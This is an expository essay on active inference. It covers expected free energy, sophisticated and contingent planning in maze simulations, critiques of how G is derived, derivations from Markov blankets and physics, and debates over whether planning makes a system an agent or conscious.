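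The formula has the same structure as the Bellman equation but applies to beliefs instead of states. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that agents in Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning already plan over their own future beliefs, and that their scheme reduces to this approach in a limiting case. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) connects the two literatures by treating G as a reward in a rho-POMDP, a POMDP whose rewards may depend on the agent's belief. The recursion can also include other agents. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the planner alternates between its own possible actions and those of a partner, with predicted observations for both.

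Friston and colleagues tested their scheme on a simulated rat in a maze much like this one, with a cue that was right 95% of the time. The rat had 32 trials of two moves each, and after the first couple of trials the reward was always on the left. A sophisticated rat that looked two moves ahead visited the cue until trial 16, then went straight to the left arm. A rat that looked only one move ahead was less sure of its choices but switched sooner, at trial 10. The researchers then made the cue mildly unpleasant. The sophisticated rat still consulted it, but switched at trial 12. The one-step rat never left the centre of the maze, so it avoided every shock but never found the reward.

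The sophisticated rat both looked further ahead and planned contingently, so this comparison does not separate the two effects. Including a rat with fixed two-move plans would have separated them. In the maze with the unpleasant path, looking two steps ahead does not help the fixed planner, so contingent planning can matter by itself. Nuijten and de Vries later tested this with equal planning horizons.

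### Keeping the search manageable

The recursion searches a tree that branches at every action and every observation. With three actions and two possible observations after each, a ten-step tree has 6^10 paths, or about 60 million, compared with 59,049 fixed sequences. There are far more contingent plans, 3^1,023, because each plan must specify an action for each of 1,023 possible histories. The agent doesn't have to list these plans because it can choose the best action separately at each point in the tree.

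Friston and colleagues reduce computation further by abandoning any branch whose action or observation has a probability below 1/16. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) points out that the agent may then miss preferred observations deeper in the tree, so it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy. For example, the agent would not plan a response to an observation with a 5% chance, even if the response mattered a great deal.

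*Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) is one of several methods that grow the tree selectively. They use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores branches that have scored well so far but occasionally tries neglected ones. The 2026 work on rho-POMDPs combines the two approaches by using G to estimate the value of what lies beyond the search's last step.

Dynamic programming avoids the forward search by starting at the horizon. It finds the best last action for every state, then works back one step at a time, using the scores it has already stored. *On efficient computation in active inference* applies this to expected free energy. For 100 states, five actions and 50 steps, a table covering every combination of state, action and step has 25,000 entries, whereas there are about 10^35 sequences of actions. This reduction is possible when the agent can list the states, but it is harder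 to achieve when the agent must plan over beliefs, because no finite table can hold every possible belief.

### When the planner gets the most reward

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* examines when an active inference agent would do as well as an agent designed only to collect reward. Its standard is Bellman optimality, which requires that no other way of choosing actions has a higher expected total reward in any state at any time. Backward induction, which works backwards from the last decision, always produces such a solution. The paper traces this method to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess.

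The main results are two theorems. The standard scheme, which scores fixed sequences, is Bellman optimal for a horizon of one step but not in general for longer ones. The recursive scheme is Bellman optimal for any finite horizon, because it becomes the same procedure as backward induction. Both theorems assume that:

- the agent knows the transition probabilities and the rewards;
- it infers hidden states exactly, if there are any;
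- its preferences are proportional to e^(βR), where R is the reward and β grows without limit.

The paper gives two related reasons why the standard scheme fails. The scheme cannot make later actions depend on the states that the agent will reach. It also adds up the weights of all the sequences that begin with a given action, including those that the agent would never complete. This summing is why the doctor chose rest even though the most probable single plan began with treatment. Fixed plans can still do just as well, consistent with the theorem, in a world without chance events or one where the agent replans soon enough.

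The condition on β limits how far the theorems apply to active inference as people normally use it. In the maze, a β of 10 would change the weight for food from 2 to 20 and the weight for a shock from −2 to −20, while the cue would still offer only 0.693 nats of information. As β grows, information gain stops mattering except as a tie-breaker. The theorems therefore show that the recursive agent collects as much reward as possible when its preferences are so strong that it has almost no other motive. With milder preferences, it may give up some reward to gain information.

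Exact inference is also a strong condition. The published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximations, and according to the paper, its performance will depend on how good these are. The paper still predicts that sophisticated inference will "vastly outperform" the standard scheme on most tasks of this kind. This is reasonable, but the theorems do not establish how often the two schemes will differ or by how much.

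The agent does not need unlimited preferences if nothing is uncertain. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) states that if the agent can see the state and each action leads to exactly one next state, sophisticated inference with a discounted infinite horizon is the same as maximizing reward, where the reward for a state is its log preference. If the agent likes all states in some region equally, and any step outside the region is irreversible, it acts to survive as long as possible.

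### Whether G is free energy carried into the future

Everything so far takes G as given, but its origin is disputed. Papers on active inference often justify G by arguing that agents minimize variational free energy, so when they plan they must minimize their future free energy. On this argument, they must use the expected value of that free energy because they don't yet know what they will observe.

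Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked this argument by working out what the expected value of future free energy would be. They call the result the free energy of the future. It resembles G, but contains a different belief:

free energy of the future = E[ ln q(s | o, π) − ln p_C(o, s) ]

G = E[ ln q(s | π) − ln p_C(o, s) ]

Here p_C(o, s) is a version of the agent's model that has been biased towards preferred outcomes. Variational free energy uses the belief that the agent holds after an observation, and so does the free energy of the future. G uses the belief from before the observation. Subtracting one line from the other gives

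G = free energy of the future − information gain

The free energy of the future differs from G in lacking the term that makes the agent curious. In the one-step maze, with exact inference and preferences over outcomes, it equals the expected cost, which is 2.254 for each arm and for the cue. An agent that minimized it would therefore have no reason to prefer the cue. Millidge and colleagues go further and say that it discourages exploration. When it is written as complexity minus accuracy, the complexity term penalizes any change of belief, as it does in variational free energy.

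Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), adds that a free energy of the future should be an upper bound on surprise, because that is what makes variational free energy useful. G is not an upper bound in the maze, where the cue has an expected surprise of 2.254 but a G of 1.561.

As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it wants. They argue that it has a clearer meaning than G and still contains an information gain. But the information gain does not guarantee curious behaviour. Under the same assumptions as before, the new score equals the risk, which is 1.561 for all three policies. The information gain still gives the cue an advantage of 0.325 nats, but another term gives the arms the same advantage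 because their outcomes are noisier.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, raise a different problem. They list four formulas for expected free energy that appear in the literature and ask whether all four follow from a single definition:

- risk over hidden states plus ambiguity;
- risk over observations plus ambiguity;
- expected cost minus information gain;
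- expected energy minus the entropy of the predicted states.

The other three follow from risk over observations only if the agent's preferred future has the same relation between states and observations as its model of the world. The agent can then prefer only those mixtures of observations that some mixture of states could produce. Champion and colleagues add that nobody has yet rigorously justified using risk over observations as the starting definition.

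The preferences used in the maze don't meet the condition. They assign a probability of 77.6% to food and 1.4% to a shock, so 79% of the preferred observations come from the arms. Even the food arm gives a shock one time in ten, so any mixture of states that puts the agent in the arms 79% of the time must produce shocks at least 7.9% of the time. The agent therefore prefers a mix of observations that its own model rules out. This doesn't invalidate the scores in the tables, because the two formulas used to compute them agree whatever the preferences are, but the same preferences can't be rewritten as preferences over states. The restriction disappears if every observation identifies its state, but then no state is hidden from the agent.

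The alternative is to start from risk over hidden states. Champion and colleagues accept that this definition has a justification, but only the formula with expected energy follows from it. It does not lead to the formula with an explicit information gain, which researchers usually cite to explain why active inference agents are curious.

These objections apply only to the claim that anything that minimizes free energy must also plan by G and therefore be curious. They don't affect G's usefulness as a score. Friston and colleagues also offer a derivation of G from statistical physics, which starts from other assumptions.

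### Curiosity written as a prior

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, accept that planning should minimize an ordinary variational free energy and change the model instead. They multiply the agent's generative model by a preference prior over states and by three "epistemic priors":

| Prior on | Proportional to e raised to the power of | Favours |
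|---|---|---|
| Plans | the entropy of the states predicted under the plan | plans that keep several states possible |
| States | minus the expected entropy of the observations there | states with clear observations |
| Observations and states together | the information gained about the model's parameters | observations that teach the agent how its world works |

For example, a plan that leads to two equally likely states gets twice the prior weight of a plan that leads to one certain state. A state with 90/10 observation noise, such as an arm of the maze, gets 0.72 times the weight of a state without noise. An observation from which the agent would learn 0.193 nats about a parameter, such as the first visit to an untried food arm, gets 1.21 times the weight of one from which it would learn nothing.

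With these priors in place, the variational free energy becomes

F = average G of the plans + complexity + constant

where G consists of risk over states and ambiguity, minus novelty. The agent can then plan with the same kind of optimization that it uses for perception. The complexity term measures how far the agent's predictions depart from its model, and it is zero if the agent predicts exactly what the model implies. In general, therefore, a plan's probability depends on its complexity as well as on its G.

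Nuijten and colleagues tested what the epistemic priors contribute by running the same optimization with and without them. In a deterministic T-maze, the agent with these priors visited the cue in all 200 episodes and always found the reward. The agent without them never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time. This agrees with Millidge and colleagues, since an ordinary free energy with preferences but no epistemic priors produced no exploration. Sophisticated inference and fixed planning with G also succeeded every time, because the agent could replan after reading the cue.

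Treating planning as inference can also make it practical in larger problems. For the T-maze, with a horizon of only four steps, a full table of joint probabilities needed 180,256 parameters. The researchers split the distribution into one factor per time step, so the number of parameters grew in proportion to the horizon. This let them run a harder task with a horizon of 20 steps, in which an agent that sees only the nine squares around it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The existing software for sophisticated inference could not handle this task because it has to list every state and observation. The new method succeeded in 89% of episodes, but it had the same success rate when a correction for over-optimistic planning replaced the epistemic priors. The agent found the key and the door simply by moving around, so it gained no advantage from the curiosity that the epistemic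 priors encourage.

### Contingent plans without a search tree

In July 2026, Nuijten and de Vries extended this approach to contingent plans. They argue that the essential feature of sophisticated inference is that future actions depend on future states, and that either a tree or a joint probability distribution over future states and actions can represent this dependence. Before taking any step, the planner can use the joint distribution to find the probability of each action given each state it might reach. It cannot do this if it treats actions and states as independent.

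They tested the idea in what they call the Reactivity Maze. Five positions form a ring, and one of two of them is the goal. A cue shows which one, but leaving the cue puts the agent at a random position on the ring, so it can't know beforehand which move will take it to the goal. The agent can also turn a knob that makes its moves less reliable. Moves that fail drop it into a safe place, where the reward is 0.33. Reaching the correct goal with the knob at full reliability earns 1, and reaching a wrong position earns −1. All six methods planned three steps ahead and played 100 episodes:

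| Method | Values information | Later actions can depend on states | Visited the cue | Reached the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | No | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Preferences, corrected for optimism | No | Yes | 0% | 44% |
| Epistemic priors | Yes | Yes | 100% | 98% |
| Epistemic priors, actions independent of states | Yes | No | 100% | 1% |
| Fixed plans scored by G | Yes | No | 55% | 12% |
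| Sophisticated inference | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |

The correction in the second row deals with a known fault in planning as inference. An agent that assumes it has reached its goal may also assume that chance events turned out in its favor. Nuijten and colleagues took the correction from 2024 work by Lázaro-Gredilla and others.

Only the two methods that valued information and also let later actions depend on states did well. One of them searches a tree and the other doesn't, which supports the claim that the tree is not essential. Every method had the same horizon, so the test avoids the confusion in the earlier comparison of simulated rats.

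The exact size of the advantage is less certain. In June, Nuijten and colleagues had reported results from 200 episodes in almost the same maze, with a slightly larger penalty for visiting the cue. Fixed planning visited the cue in 66% of those episodes and succeeded in 61%, compared with a 12% success rate in July. They attributed the 61% to replanning, because once the agent has read the cue and seen where it has landed, a fixed move is enough to reach the goal if the knob is at full reliability. Replanning should have helped the fixed planner in July for the same reason, and also the method that visited the cue every time but succeeded only once. Nuijten and de Vries attribute these failures to the fact that actions did not depend on states, but they do not explain why replanning helped so much less than in June.

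### Do the added priors explain curiosity?

Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the epistemic priors so that G would appear in the result. The same method would work for almost any score a designer wants an agent to minimize, because multiplying the agent's model by e^(−score) adds that score to the free energy. Reversing the signs in the three epistemic priors would produce an agent that avoids information while still minimizing a variational free energy. So the result shows that curiosity is compatible with minimizing free energy, but it doesn't show that curiosity follows from it.

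The priors are also unusual because they depend on the beliefs that the agent is trying to infer, whereas a prior is normally what the agent assumes before it infers anything. The optimization therefore has to find beliefs and priors that fit each other. Nuijten and colleagues report that it did so reliably in all their tests, which is evidence that the method is practical but does not explain why an agent should have such priors.

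A defender could answer that modelers also put preferences in by hand. Nobody expects the free energy principle to prove that a rat likes food, and evolution might have given animals a taste for information as it did a taste for food. This position is coherent, but a defender who takes it can no longer claim that active inference produces curiosity without the added bonus that reinforcement learners need.

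Some information-seeking needs no special prior. In the two-step maze, a contingent planner with only preferences would still value the cue at 1.600 nats. It may therefore seem odd that the agents without epistemic priors never visited the cue in the July experiment, even though their later actions could depend on states.

The likely reason is that the experiment let those later actions depend directly on which position was the goal, whether or not the agent had visited the cue. The agent could therefore plan as if it would head for the correct goal anyway, so visiting the cue did not improve the plan. A planner whose later actions depend only on what it has actually observed would have a reason to visit the cue even without epistemic priors. It would need them only to seek information that has no foreseeable use within its planning horizon.

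## Attempts to derive agency from physics

Friston's group also argues for expected free energy from physics, without first assuming an agent. They start with any system whose parts move under forces and noise, and look for things within it that have a boundary. They conclude that large enough things of this kind behave as if they chose their actions by expected free energy. If so, curiosity would follow from the physics rather than having to be added as a prior.

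### From a boundary to a belief

The starting point is an equation of motion with noise, which physicists call a Langevin equation:

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x stands for all the states of the system, f(x) is how they would move if nothing disturbed them, and ω is the random fluctuation. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, sort the states into four groups by what can move them directly:

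| States | What moves them directly | Example in a single cell |
|---|---|---|
| External | External, sensory and active states | The cell's surroundings |
| Sensory | External, sensory and active states | The surface of the membrane |
| Active | Sensory, active and internal states | Filaments of the skeleton beneath the membrane |
| Internal | Sensory, active and internal states | The rest of the cell's interior |

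The sensory, active and internal states together make up a "particle", which can be anything from a molecule to a person. External and internal states never influence each other directly, so the sensory and active states form a Markov blanket between them.

The next step uses this boundary to define a belief. Each event at the blanket has a most likely internal response and a probability distribution over what is happening outside. If different events always have different most likely responses, each of these responses corresponds to exactly one distribution. Friston and colleagues call that distribution the belief that the internal states encode. Because they define the belief as the correct distribution, its error is zero, its variational free energy equals surprise, and the most likely internal response minimizes free energy by construction.

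"Encode" here means only that someone who knew the whole system could look up the distribution from the internal response. A seismograph that drew a different trace for every history of shaking would meet this requirement, since each trace would correspond to one distribution over possible earthquakes.

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues point out that one could also swap the labels and describe the external states as tracking the internal ones. A pond would then hold beliefs about its fish. The paper needs a further assumption about noise to explain why the fish looks purposeful and the pond does not.

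### States and paths

A state description gives the probability of finding a system in each state, while a path description gives the probability of each whole trajectory. For a commuter, the state description would give the share of the day she spends at home, on the train and at work, and the path description would also give the order in which she visits them.

The state description needs a steady state, in which the probabilities have stopped changing. Otherwise, a boundary defined by those probabilities might exist for only a moment. The path description does not need this assumption. As long as external and internal states never move each other directly, and their noise is independent, their paths are independent once the starting state and the blanket's path are known. The most likely path, which physicists call the path of least action, is the one that the system follows when the noise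 is zero. ("Action" here is a measure of how improbable a path is.)

Paths matter for planning because an internal path corresponds to a belief about how things outside unfold over time, whereas an internal state corresponds to a belief about how they are now. This gives the model temporal depth and allows a whole course of action to be scored based on the observations that go with it. Friston and colleagues write that particles with little noise "appear to plan their actions".

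The mathematics does not determine how far ahead such a particle looks. For continuous motion, both papers by Friston and colleagues represent a path by its present position, velocity, acceleration and so on, which is generally accurate only over a short interval. In the paper on strange things, they say they were deliberately vague about the timescale, which allows the theory to cover both a cell that follows a chemical trail by reflex and a curious animal with a long horizon. In the discrete version, the modeller sets the horizon when writing the generative model.

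### Precise agents

Nothing so far distinguishes a candle flame from a concierge, to use Friston and colleagues' example. They propose that the difference is noise. Random fluctuations affect a microscopic particle but average out in a large body, which therefore responds predictably to its surroundings. They call such a body a precise particle, or, in the paper on strange things, a conservative one. This also explains why the fish, which is precise, looks purposeful and the pond, which is noisy, does not.

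Friston and colleagues argue that the combined activity of thousands of neurons is almost free of noise, even though individual neurons are noisy. They compare studying a single neuron to studying a single molecule to understand how a fluid flows.

Da Costa and colleagues give a short derivation of expected free energy from this assumption. They divide the system into an external path s, the agent's observations o and its actions a. An agent is precise if the external path completely determines its observations and actions. A decision is a choice of future actions given the agent's history, and agency is the process of making and executing decisions. The derivation begins with how improbable a course of action is:

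−ln P(a) = E[ ln P(s | a) − ln P(s, o) ] + E[ ln P(o | s, a) − ln P(a | s, o) ]

All of these probabilities also depend on the agent's history, omitted here for brevity. The averages are over the external paths and observations that go with the action. This equation only rearranges the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any system.

The assumption of precision removes the second average. If the external path determines both the observations and the actions, then P(o | s, a) and P(a | s, o) are both 1, and their logarithms are zero. What remains has the form of expected free energy:

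−ln P(a) = E[ ln P(s | a) − ln P(s, o) ] = G(a)

Da Costa and colleagues interpret P(s | a) as the agent's predictions and P(s, o) as its preferences. Because this score has the same parts as before, they conclude that any behaviour that meets their assumptions combines exploration with the pursuit of preferences.

The result depends heavily on the agent having no randomness of its own. Suppose an agent randomly chooses between two actions, picking the first nine times in ten, and neither action changes anything outside the agent. Both actions then have a G of 0, although one is nine times as likely as the other. Da Costa and colleagues reply that a detailed enough description of the environment determines the behavior of anything that obeys classical mechanics. This reply applies to the example only if that description includes whatever drives the agent's random choice.

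### Applying the derivation to a thermostat

A thermostat can meet all of these assumptions. Suppose that 10% of nights are freezing, 20% are cold and 70% are mild. The thermostat reads the temperature without error and turns the heating on when the night is freezing or cold. The weather completely determines what the thermostat does, so the thermostat is a precise agent.

| Action | Probability | Expected cost | Information gain | G |
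|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating on | 0.30 | 1.840 | 0.637 | 1.204 |
| Heating off | 0.70 | 0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |

In both rows, G equals −ln P(a), as the derivation requires. The thermostat even appears curious, because turning the heating on has an information gain of 0.637 nats. The night could be freezing or cold, and the reading shows which. But the thermostat never compares heating with not heating. Someone calculated G from the probabilities of the thermostat's behaviour, and G plays no part in producing that behaviour.

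The thermostat's "preferences" are only the probabilities of the three kinds of night, so it prefers mild nights because they are common, although it has no influence over the weather. Ambiguity is zero, as it must be for any precise agent, because the external path fully determines the observations. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for such particles, but say that modellers keep it so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations.

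In a planning agent, the designer chooses the preferences, and they can differ from what usually happens. The maze agent's preferences give a shock a probability of 1.4%, but the agent receives a shock on its first move about 30% of the time. The physical derivation would require the preferred probability to be about 30% too. Da Costa and colleagues allow the modeller to specify preferences separately, provided the preferences agree with the predictions on anything the two models share. This makes G useful for building agents, but the derivation no longer guarantees that an agent will choose actions by G, so the designer has to impose that rule.

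A defender could point to the fish, which stays in water, as evidence that what an animal usually experiences does reveal its preferences. This is plausible for the conditions that keep an animal alive, but less so for what an individual experiences over its lifetime, since a patient who was ill on most days would count as preferring illness.

### Strange particles

Friston and colleagues call what a thermostat does homeostasis. To get closer to planning, they define a "strange particle", a special kind of precise particle whose active states do not directly influence its internal states. The internal states therefore have to infer the particle's own actions from their sensory consequences, just as they infer the state of the world. The name comes from the "strange loop" of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Similarly, the brain in the early reflex models received information about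 the arm's movement through receptors in the muscle.

The belief encoded by a strange particle therefore covers both external paths and active paths:

q(external, active) = P(external, active | sensory)

A belief about actions needs a prior. Because the particle is precise, actions with a lower expected free energy (G) are more likely, so the correct prior favours them. Friston and colleagues say the particle looks as if it believes it acts like a precise particle. They identify this step with planning as inference.

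Their example is a fish looking for food. An observer sees the fish swim towards the food. From the fish's point of view, it is moving through the water in a way that happens to bring food to its mouth. The fish predicts this movement and its reflexes produce it, but the fish does not know that it is the cause.

Two simulations in the same paper show that a strange system may or may not plan. In the first, an agent writes by hand. Its model contains six states that become active in turn, and each pulls the finger towards a different place. The agent predicts these pulls, and its joints move to fulfil the predictions. The modellers wrote the sequence into the equations, so the agent never has to consider another movement.

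In the second simulation, an agent looks at a picture of a face to work out whether it is upright, inverted or rotated. Unlike the first agent, it compares alternatives. Before each of eight eye movements, it computes expected free energy for the places where it could look next. The modellers removed its preferences, so it looks wherever it expects to learn most.

### Knowing that an action is one's own

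The fish cannot discover that it causes its own movements, because it has beliefs about the outside world and its actions but none about its internal states. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) extends the theory to systems that have beliefs about their own internal states. In a metacognitive particle, one set of internal states encodes beliefs about another set, which encodes beliefs about the world.

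Sandved-Smith and Da Costa distinguish two kinds of metacognitive particle. In a passive one, the higher level can affect the lower-level beliefs only through the blanket that the two levels share. Their example is someone who notices with surprise that she can no longer taste coffee, reflects on it and acts accordingly. An active metacognitive particle has a second particle inside the first, with its own blanket. The inner particle can change the outer one's beliefs directly, which they call mental action. For instance, it can increase the precision of some beliefs, which they compare to paying attention.

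Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose that the sense of agency is an active particle's belief that its actions depend on its lower-level internal states. A particle that believes the two are independent has no sense of agency. They also suggest measuring the strength of this sense by how much information the particle believes its internal states and actions share.

Mathematically, this belief is a joint probability distribution, which can express that two things are correlated but not that one causes the other. If a machine moved a patient's arm whenever she intended to move it, her intentions and movements would be as closely correlated as if she had moved it herself. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa say the belief is about causal dependence, but their formula does not distinguish the two cases. They also leave to future work the exact conditions under which metacognitive particles exist and numerical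 simulations of the particles' beliefs.

### Different meanings of agency

These papers use "agency" for several different things:

| Meaning of agency | Does the thermostat have it? | Does it require comparing alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions depend on internal states | Yes | No |
| The system makes and executes decisions | Yes, by the mathematical definition | Only if "choice" has its ordinary meaning |
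| The system knows that it is the author of its actions | No | No |

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa use the first meaning of agency to describe a strange particle. Friston and colleagues set a slightly stricter condition, basing the particle's apparent agency on its beliefs about its own actions. The second meaning comes from Da Costa and colleagues, and the third is the sense of agency.

Evidence that a system has a sense of agency is not evidence that it plans, and the reverse is also true. For example, a driver who changes gear out of habit knows that she did it, although she considered no alternative. A chess program compares thousands of moves without needing to believe that it is the player.

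### How many systems meet the assumptions

In *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022) examined the state description in the simplest systems they could, linear systems with weak coupling. They found that its requirements hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. To meet them, a system must have no asymmetries between perception and action, a condition that living things very rarely meet.

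A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose that an external state x pushes a boundary state b, which pushes an internal state m:

dx/dt = −x + noise

db/dt = −b + 2x + noise

dm/dt = −m + 2b + noise

The noise is independent and equally strong in each equation. The external state x and the internal state m do not directly influence each other, but the boundary b still fails as a Markov blanket between them. In the steady state, x and m have a correlation of −0.21 conditional on the present value of b. This correlation remains because m depends on past values of b, which its present value does not determine.

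Friston and colleagues exclude systems like this one by definition. Their derivation requires several terms in the equations to each be zero, and they call systems in which nonzero terms cancel out "edge cases". The example is such a case, although it is only a one-way chain from the outside to the inside. Aguilera and colleagues' findings suggest that the exclusion removes most systems of interest.

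Their second objection is that the state description treats the average internal state for a given boundary state as if it moved according to the system's equations. In the example, the average value of m when b equals 1 is 1.33, but if b stays at 1, m moves towards 2. The average is lower because it includes times when b had only just reached 1, so it depends on the history of the interaction.

In this example, the path description answers both objections. Given the whole path of b, the path of m adds no information about x. If b stays at 1, the most likely path of m approaches 2, as the equations require. Friston and colleagues adopted this description in their paper on strange things partly because it requires no assumption about a steady state.

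The path description still requires each blanket path to produce a different internal path. Friston and colleagues cite a proved condition for linear systems, but for nonlinear systems, which include brains, they argue only that many will qualify. So the path description seems more general than the state description, but nobody has established how many living things it covers.

### Whether the boundary is in the world

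In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) raise a philosophical objection that would remain even if the mathematics had no gaps. The Markov blanket began as a statistical tool for finding which variables can be ignored when inferring another. In the literature on the free energy principle, it has also come to mean the physical boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues call the statistical tool a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the physical boundary a Friston blanket. They argue that the usefulness of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist.

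In a doctor's model of a patient, tomorrow's condition might depend only on today's condition and treatment, which then form a Markov blanket between yesterday's condition and tomorrow's. This helps with calculation, but no physical boundary separates the two days. If the doctor added yesterday's dose to the model as a separate influence on tomorrow's condition, the blanket would include that dose too, even though nothing about the patient had changed.

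Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish inference with a model, in which a scientist uses a model to learn about a system, from inference within a model, in which the system itself makes the inference. Only inference within a model could support claims about where an agent really ends, and they argue that it needs additional philosophical premises.

Maxwell Ramstead's reply, *The Empire Strikes Back* (2022), disputes both distinctions. He considers the second in light of instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are tools that need not literally describe what they model. This is a reasonable defence of using Markov blankets in models, but it gives less support for using them to discover which things are agents.

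Another possible reply is empirical. Friston and colleagues suggest recording a particle and its surroundings over time, fitting models of their dynamics and testing which pattern of influences fits best. They cite earlier work that applied such a method to brain imaging data, but say it remains to be seen how well these procedures work in practice. Even if a boundary fit the recorded data better than the alternatives, that result could change if the researchers recorded different variables.

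### What "as if" permits

The two papers by Friston and colleagues differ in how much they claim. In *The free energy principle made simpler*, they ask whether describing a particle as performing inference is only "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the particle's most likely paths are the same as those of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm engineers use to estimate a changing state from noisy measurements. They say this takes the theory beyond "as if" arguments.

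The match with a filter is more informative than a resemblance in outward behaviour, because it also covers the internal paths. But this filter estimates what is happening outside the agent, and an agent could do that while still responding by reflex, without predicting the results of actions it might not take.

Friston and colleagues are more cautious in the paper on strange things. They argue that internal states are unobservable by definition, since they lie behind the blanket, so one can say only that it "looks as if" they infer what is outside. They also cite the complete class theorem from statistics, which holds that any combination of behaviour and preferences is optimal under some prior beliefs. An observer who can choose the priors can therefore always describe the behaviour as rational.

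In an "as if" description, a system's actions are distributed as they would be if it minimized expected free energy. One can use this description to predict the actions, but it does not imply that the system represents several courses of action, works out their consequences and compares them.

Internal states can sometimes be observed in practice. Friston and colleagues themselves note that neuroscientists look behind the brain's blanket with imaging, electrical recordings and invasive procedures. Opening a thermostat's case is enough to see that it contains a sensor and a switch but nothing that predicts how cold the house would get if the heating stayed off.

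## The argument that planning makes a system an agent

The derivations from physics describe a thermostat and a person in the same terms, so they don't distinguish an agent from something that merely persists. Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, argues that the difference is planning, and compares a virus with a vegan to show this. Both keep their surprise low, and an observer can describe both as making inferences about their surroundings, but only the vegan works out what different actions would lead to.

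### From the consequences of action to agency

The argument has six steps:

1. A living thing keeps returning to a limited range of states, which means that it acts to keep its surprise low.
2. The consequences of an action come after the action.
3. To infer those consequences, a system needs a model that reaches into the future.
4. A system with such a model can simulate several futures, each under a different action, and select the action with the least surprising expected outcome.
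5. Selecting actions in this way gives them a purpose and has the hallmarks of agency.
6. Viruses and natural selection lower surprise without selecting in this way.

Friston concludes that one could describe systems with such models as agents. He adds that the models must also extend into the past, because the present lies within the period they cover.

He regards natural selection as a form of inference too, in which each type of organism is a hypothesis about what can survive in a given environment. But natural selection tests these hypotheses only through the actual lives and deaths of separate organisms, whereas a single system that plans can compare its own possible futures and reject a fatal one without living through it.

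Selection can also happen inside one system without planning. Friston mentions selection among dendritic spines, the small outgrowths on which a neuron receives signals. The spines compete within a single brain, but their competition does not simulate possible futures. His argument therefore depends more on the simulation than on where the selection happens.

It is hard to dispute that actions have consequences, or that predicting them takes a model of the future. The step from having such a model to using it to choose actions is weaker. A weather service predicts storms without choosing which ones occur. Friston argues that systems with these models must select the actions that minimize expected surprise, because a system that selected other actions could not exist. This shows at most that surviving systems have so far acted well enough to survive. A virus has also done that without choosing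 anything. Survival doesn't rule out bad choices either, since a person who takes up smoking may live another fifty years.

### The further claim about self-consciousness

After describing planners as agents, Friston also calls them conscious, arguing that they have beliefs about what it is like to act. He adds that a moving creature is self-conscious if and only if it models the consequences of its actions. Someone can accept that planners are agents and reject both of these further claims.

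Philosophers use the phrase "what it is like" to refer to felt experience. The agent in the maze has beliefs about acting, such as the belief that going left will bring food half the time, but the argument gives no reason to think that these beliefs come with any experience.

The essay also contains two conditions for self-consciousness that conflict if taken literally. Modelling the consequences of action is supposed to be sufficient, but Friston also says that a self-conscious system needs a model that distinguishes self from others. He asks whether a creature with no idea of other minds would ever need the hypothesis that it is self-conscious. The maze agent meets the first condition but not the second, because it models the consequences of its actions but has no model of anyone else.

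Friston draws some support from medicine. People with reduced consciousness respond only by reflex, which suggests to him that the level of consciousness corresponds to how far into the future and past a person's model reaches. He notes that researchers often look for awareness in barely responsive patients by asking them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. But a patient who can do this must also understand and remember the request, and anaesthesia removes those abilities along with planning. These observations fit his view but don't show that planning is the ability that matters for consciousness.

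### Kind or degree

Friston's essay distinguishes a virus from a vegan in two ways. One is the "thickness" of the system's model, which comes in degrees. He suggests that a person's model becomes thicker on waking and thinner in sleep. The other is whether the system selects among its own simulated futures, which is closer to a yes-or-no question.

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, raise a similar concern. Any system with a Markov blanket performs active inference in the broad sense, including two pendulums that influence each other's swing. If the theory calls both a pendulum and an animal autonomous, it may explain nothing about autonomy. They therefore distinguish "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference, in which an organism can adjust how its senses and movements connect it to its environment. They present this as a difference in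 kind, since only adaptive active inference makes a system autonomous.

An organism can modulate that connection without comparing possible futures. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, uses chemical feedback to adjust the sensitivity of its receptors as the concentration of chemicals around it changes, so it can still detect small changes when food is plentiful. Whether adaptive active inference amounts to planning therefore depends on how the organism modulates the connection.

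Kirchhoff and colleagues also say that an organism is a model of its surroundings and need not contain a representation of them. A fish's body, for instance, reflects the dynamics of water. Being a model in this sense is not enough for planning, which requires a model that the system can run forward under different actions. A fish cannot use the shape of its body to work out where it would end up after turning left rather than right.

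In 2020, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy placed the important step between regulation that anticipates needs and regulation that compares alternatives. A body that raises its blood pressure just before standing up is anticipating a need, which physiologists call allostasis, but it isn't comparing alternatives, as a creature does when it considers whether to stand up at all. They too treat this as a difference of kind, though they offer it as the mark of cognition and not specifically of agency.

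*Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, from the same year, leans toward the opposite view. Friston and colleagues place shallow and deep models on one scale because any model written as equations of change implies something about the next moment, and one can write such a model for a thermostat. They suggest that a better distinction might be between models with a single trajectory into the future and models with several, which depend on what the system does and so give it a choice.

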